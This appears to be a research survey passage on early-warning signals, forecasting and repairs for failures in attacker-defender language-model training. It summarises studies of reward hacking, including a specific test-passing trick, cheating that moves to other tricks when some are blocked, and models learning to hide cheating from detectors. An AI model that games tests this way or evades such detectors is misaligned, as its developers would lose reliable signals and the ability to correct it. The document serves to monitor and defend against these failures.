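A limited search found no study that compares how early several signals warn of failure in attacker-defender training. Tava's follow-up comes closest, because it logs many signals at every iteration, but it covers a single failure with one run per setting. One possible early warning from its results is the average advantage of attacks grouped by opening. In the co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening already had a positive average advantage at iteration 9, seven iterations before diversity crossed 0.75. This signal takes almost no extra computation, but nobody has tested it as an alarm.

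In reinforcement learning more generally, *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats reward as a lagging indicator. In its runs, the number of turns per episode spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell, and it suggests setting an alarm at roughly 1.5 times the normal number. A team training multi-turn attackers could also log turns per episode. But the lead time can only be measured for failures that eventually lower the reward, and many degenerate outcomes never do.

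Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning in what the model had learned about its reward. They trained coding models with GRPO, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward and a complete set to check the results. A program could pass the incomplete tests by cheating, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25% of answers at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164.

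At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what trick it used. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating began.

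The score also predicted future cheating better than current behaviour did. Among checkpoints that cheated on fewer than 5% of answers, those with low scores reached an average of 5% cheating 20 steps later, and those with high scores reached 37%. Checkpoints that already cheated on 15% to 30% of answers but had low scores reached only 25%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 40-step lead. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, although the order holds for nearby values. A simpler signal, the familiar pattern of a rising training reward and a falling independent score, might also have warned as early. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the reward's tests climbed to 86%. The main analysis compares the probe only with the current rate of cheating. A version of the probe that reads the model's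 internal activations moved a few steps earlier still, but it relied on directions computed from the step-200 checkpoint, so a team could not have used it live in that run.

A team can also try to predict before training when a failure is likely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that stores, for every training problem, the probabilities that the model's answer will be correct, a cheat or something else. The simulator repeatedly draws answers from these probabilities and then updates the probabilities. The updates account for effects between problems, since rewarding a cheat on one problem can encourage cheating on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes.

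| Method | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

Onset here is the first step at which at least half of the answers cheat. The first row may matter more to a monitoring team than the second. When five real runs were used to predict the median onset of five other runs of the same recipe, the error was almost a quarter, so one healthy run is weak evidence of when the next one will fail. The rate of cheating before training was not a reliable predictor either, as some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the threshold.

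A cautious monitoring schedule depends more on the early end of the forecast distribution than on the median. For the 20th percentile, SimHack was only slightly better than the five real runs (a penalty of 0.079 against 0.083, where lower is better), so a team with such a forecast should start checking closely well before that percentile.

Both studies concern coding tasks with known ways to cheat, a fixed pool of problems and a complete set of tests to identify the cheats. In attacker-defender training, the attacker keeps writing new prompts, both models change, and no test can settle whether an answer is harmful. The 40-step lead and the 11.3% error shouldn't carry over to this setting, though the methods might. A team could show the defender harmful answers that the training judge had wrongly passed and ask whether each is safe, whether the judge would accept it, and why. The team would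 need examples of the judge's mistakes before the run, and would learn little from the probe about mistakes that nobody had found yet. To adapt SimHack, it would have to track the behaviour of both the attacker and the defender, and would probably need a set of reference runs for each kind of failure.

### Why a signal loses value once training optimises it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains this partly by compression: a score gives the same value to many different behaviours, and training moves towards whichever is easiest to produce.

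Perplexity is a simple example. An attack of 20 gibberish tokens with an average surprise of 8 has a perplexity of about 3,000. If the reward favours low perplexity, the attacker can add 180 tokens of stock text with an average surprise of 1. This lowers the overall average to (160 + 180) / 200, or 1.7, and the perplexity to about 5.5, which hides the gibberish without removing it.

Diversity scores have the same weakness, because adding a different irrelevant sentence to each attack would probably increase the distances between attacks. The entropy bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested improved both diversity scores without adding much real variety.

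Putting a detector into the reward may also teach the model to hide its cheating from the detector, a risk that Deng and colleagues raise, citing earlier work. The detector's alarms would then stop even though the model was still cheating.

A team should therefore keep some signals out of the reward entirely: an independent judge, the human labels, an outside set of attacks, a set of borderline harmless prompts and, if diversity is rewarded, a separate measure of it. When the rewarded measure improves and the held-back one doesn't, the rewarded one is no longer informative.

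Choosing checkpoints by a signal optimises for that signal, though less strongly than training on it does. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. On average, the checkpoint with the best reading will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on the unopened final test set avoids this bias.

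### Responses in order of cost

1. **Inspect samples.** This takes minutes, and training can continue meanwhile. A larger probe reading on the saved checkpoints belongs here too.

2. **Pause one player.** If the attacker has weakened, pausing the defender gives the attacker a chance to catch up. If the defender has become too cautious, the team can pause the attacker and train the defender on more harmless prompts. Long pauses are risky. An attacker may narrow sooner against a frozen defender, as one of Tava's runs suggests, and a defender that faces an unchanging attacker may learn only its template. With shared weights, training either role still changes the other.

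3. **Return to a saved checkpoint.** The right one comes from before the first sign of trouble, which may be well before the alarm. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, a checkpoint from shortly before step 164 would have been below the threshold for sustained cheating, but its probe score was already high. Continuing with the same settings may only repeat the failure. If it comes back under new random seeds, the recipe is probably at fault.

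4. **Change the data mix or the reward.** Borderline harmless prompts help with over-refusal, and jailbreaks from outside the run give the defender attacks that its own attacker doesn't write. For lost requests, faithfulness works better as a gate than as a bonus. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each attack prompt as *f* × (*c* + *k*) / 200, where *f* is faithfulness, *c* is how well it follows the assigned strategy and *k* is coherence, each from 0 to 10. This part of the reward is zero if the request is gone, however well written the prompt is. Rewards from before and after such a change aren't comparable, so only the fixed probes can show whether it helped.

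5. **Restart.** This makes sense when repaired runs keep failing or when the starting attacker was the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when neither model has any preliminary training, the defender dominates, because it is easier to deflect weak attacks than to discover good ones. A restart should therefore begin with an attacker that can already attack.

A run that never triggers an alarm also needs a stopping rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the version of the defender from when the attack reward levels off, because they think further training only risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. This is reasonable if the attacker is still strong against frozen opponents. If it isn't, the reward may have levelled off because the attacker is stuck.

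Hard stopping conditions are still useful for gross breakdowns, even though Tava's three did not catch the loss of diversity. Tava also decided in advance to count any stopped run as a failure and not replace it. A team comparing recipes should do the same, since leaving out failed runs would make an unstable recipe look reliable.

### Checking that a repair worked

The cleanest way to test a repair is to continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the repair and one without. Beigi and colleagues did this at about step 180, with a model that was cheating in 40% of its answers.

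| Change to the reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Block two of the three known tricks | cheating moved to the remaining trick, reaching 49% to 61% of answers after 60 steps |
| Use the complete tests | cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73 |
| Use the complete tests for 80 steps, then the flawed ones again | sustained cheating returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 from the start |

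Blocking the known tricks one at a time is therefore a weak fix if others remain. Training with the correct reward changed the model's behavior, but the model apparently retained the tricks it had learned. Its quick return to cheating isn't enough to prove this, because general coding skill might also shorten the time it takes to discover a trick. A fairer comparison would also include a model trained on the complete tests from the start and then on the flawed ones.

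In attacker-defender training, the equivalent test is to bring back the conditions that caused the failure. If the team fixed over-refusal by adding harmless prompts, it can briefly train a copy of the repaired defender on the old prompt mix. If over-refusal returns much faster than it first appeared, that suggests the repair only suppressed it. A repair can fail this severe test and still be good enough if it stays in place.

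The signal that triggered the alarm should recover on held-out prompts, and so should a held-back signal for the same failure. The other signals should not get worse. For example, the attacker's faithfulness should not fall as its diversity recovers.

The recovery also has to last. Tava's run with half the learning rate narrowed only in its second half, so anyone who stopped the test halfway would have concluded that the problem was solved. A sensible minimum is to continue for twice as long as the original failure took to appear. Several runs are also necessary. If 60% of unrepaired runs fail by a given step, a single repaired run would pass that step without failing 40% of the time even if the repair did nothing, while three runs would all do so only about 6% of the time.

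On current evidence, a lower learning rate and continued defender updates only delay the narrowing of attacks. Tava suggests changing the reward or how the advantage is calculated from it, but hasn't tested either. A delay can be enough if training ends before the failure occurs. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, and in real runs these delayed the onset of cheating by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before they began cheating. But the flawed reward was still there, so anyone who extends such a run would have to monitor it as closely as before.
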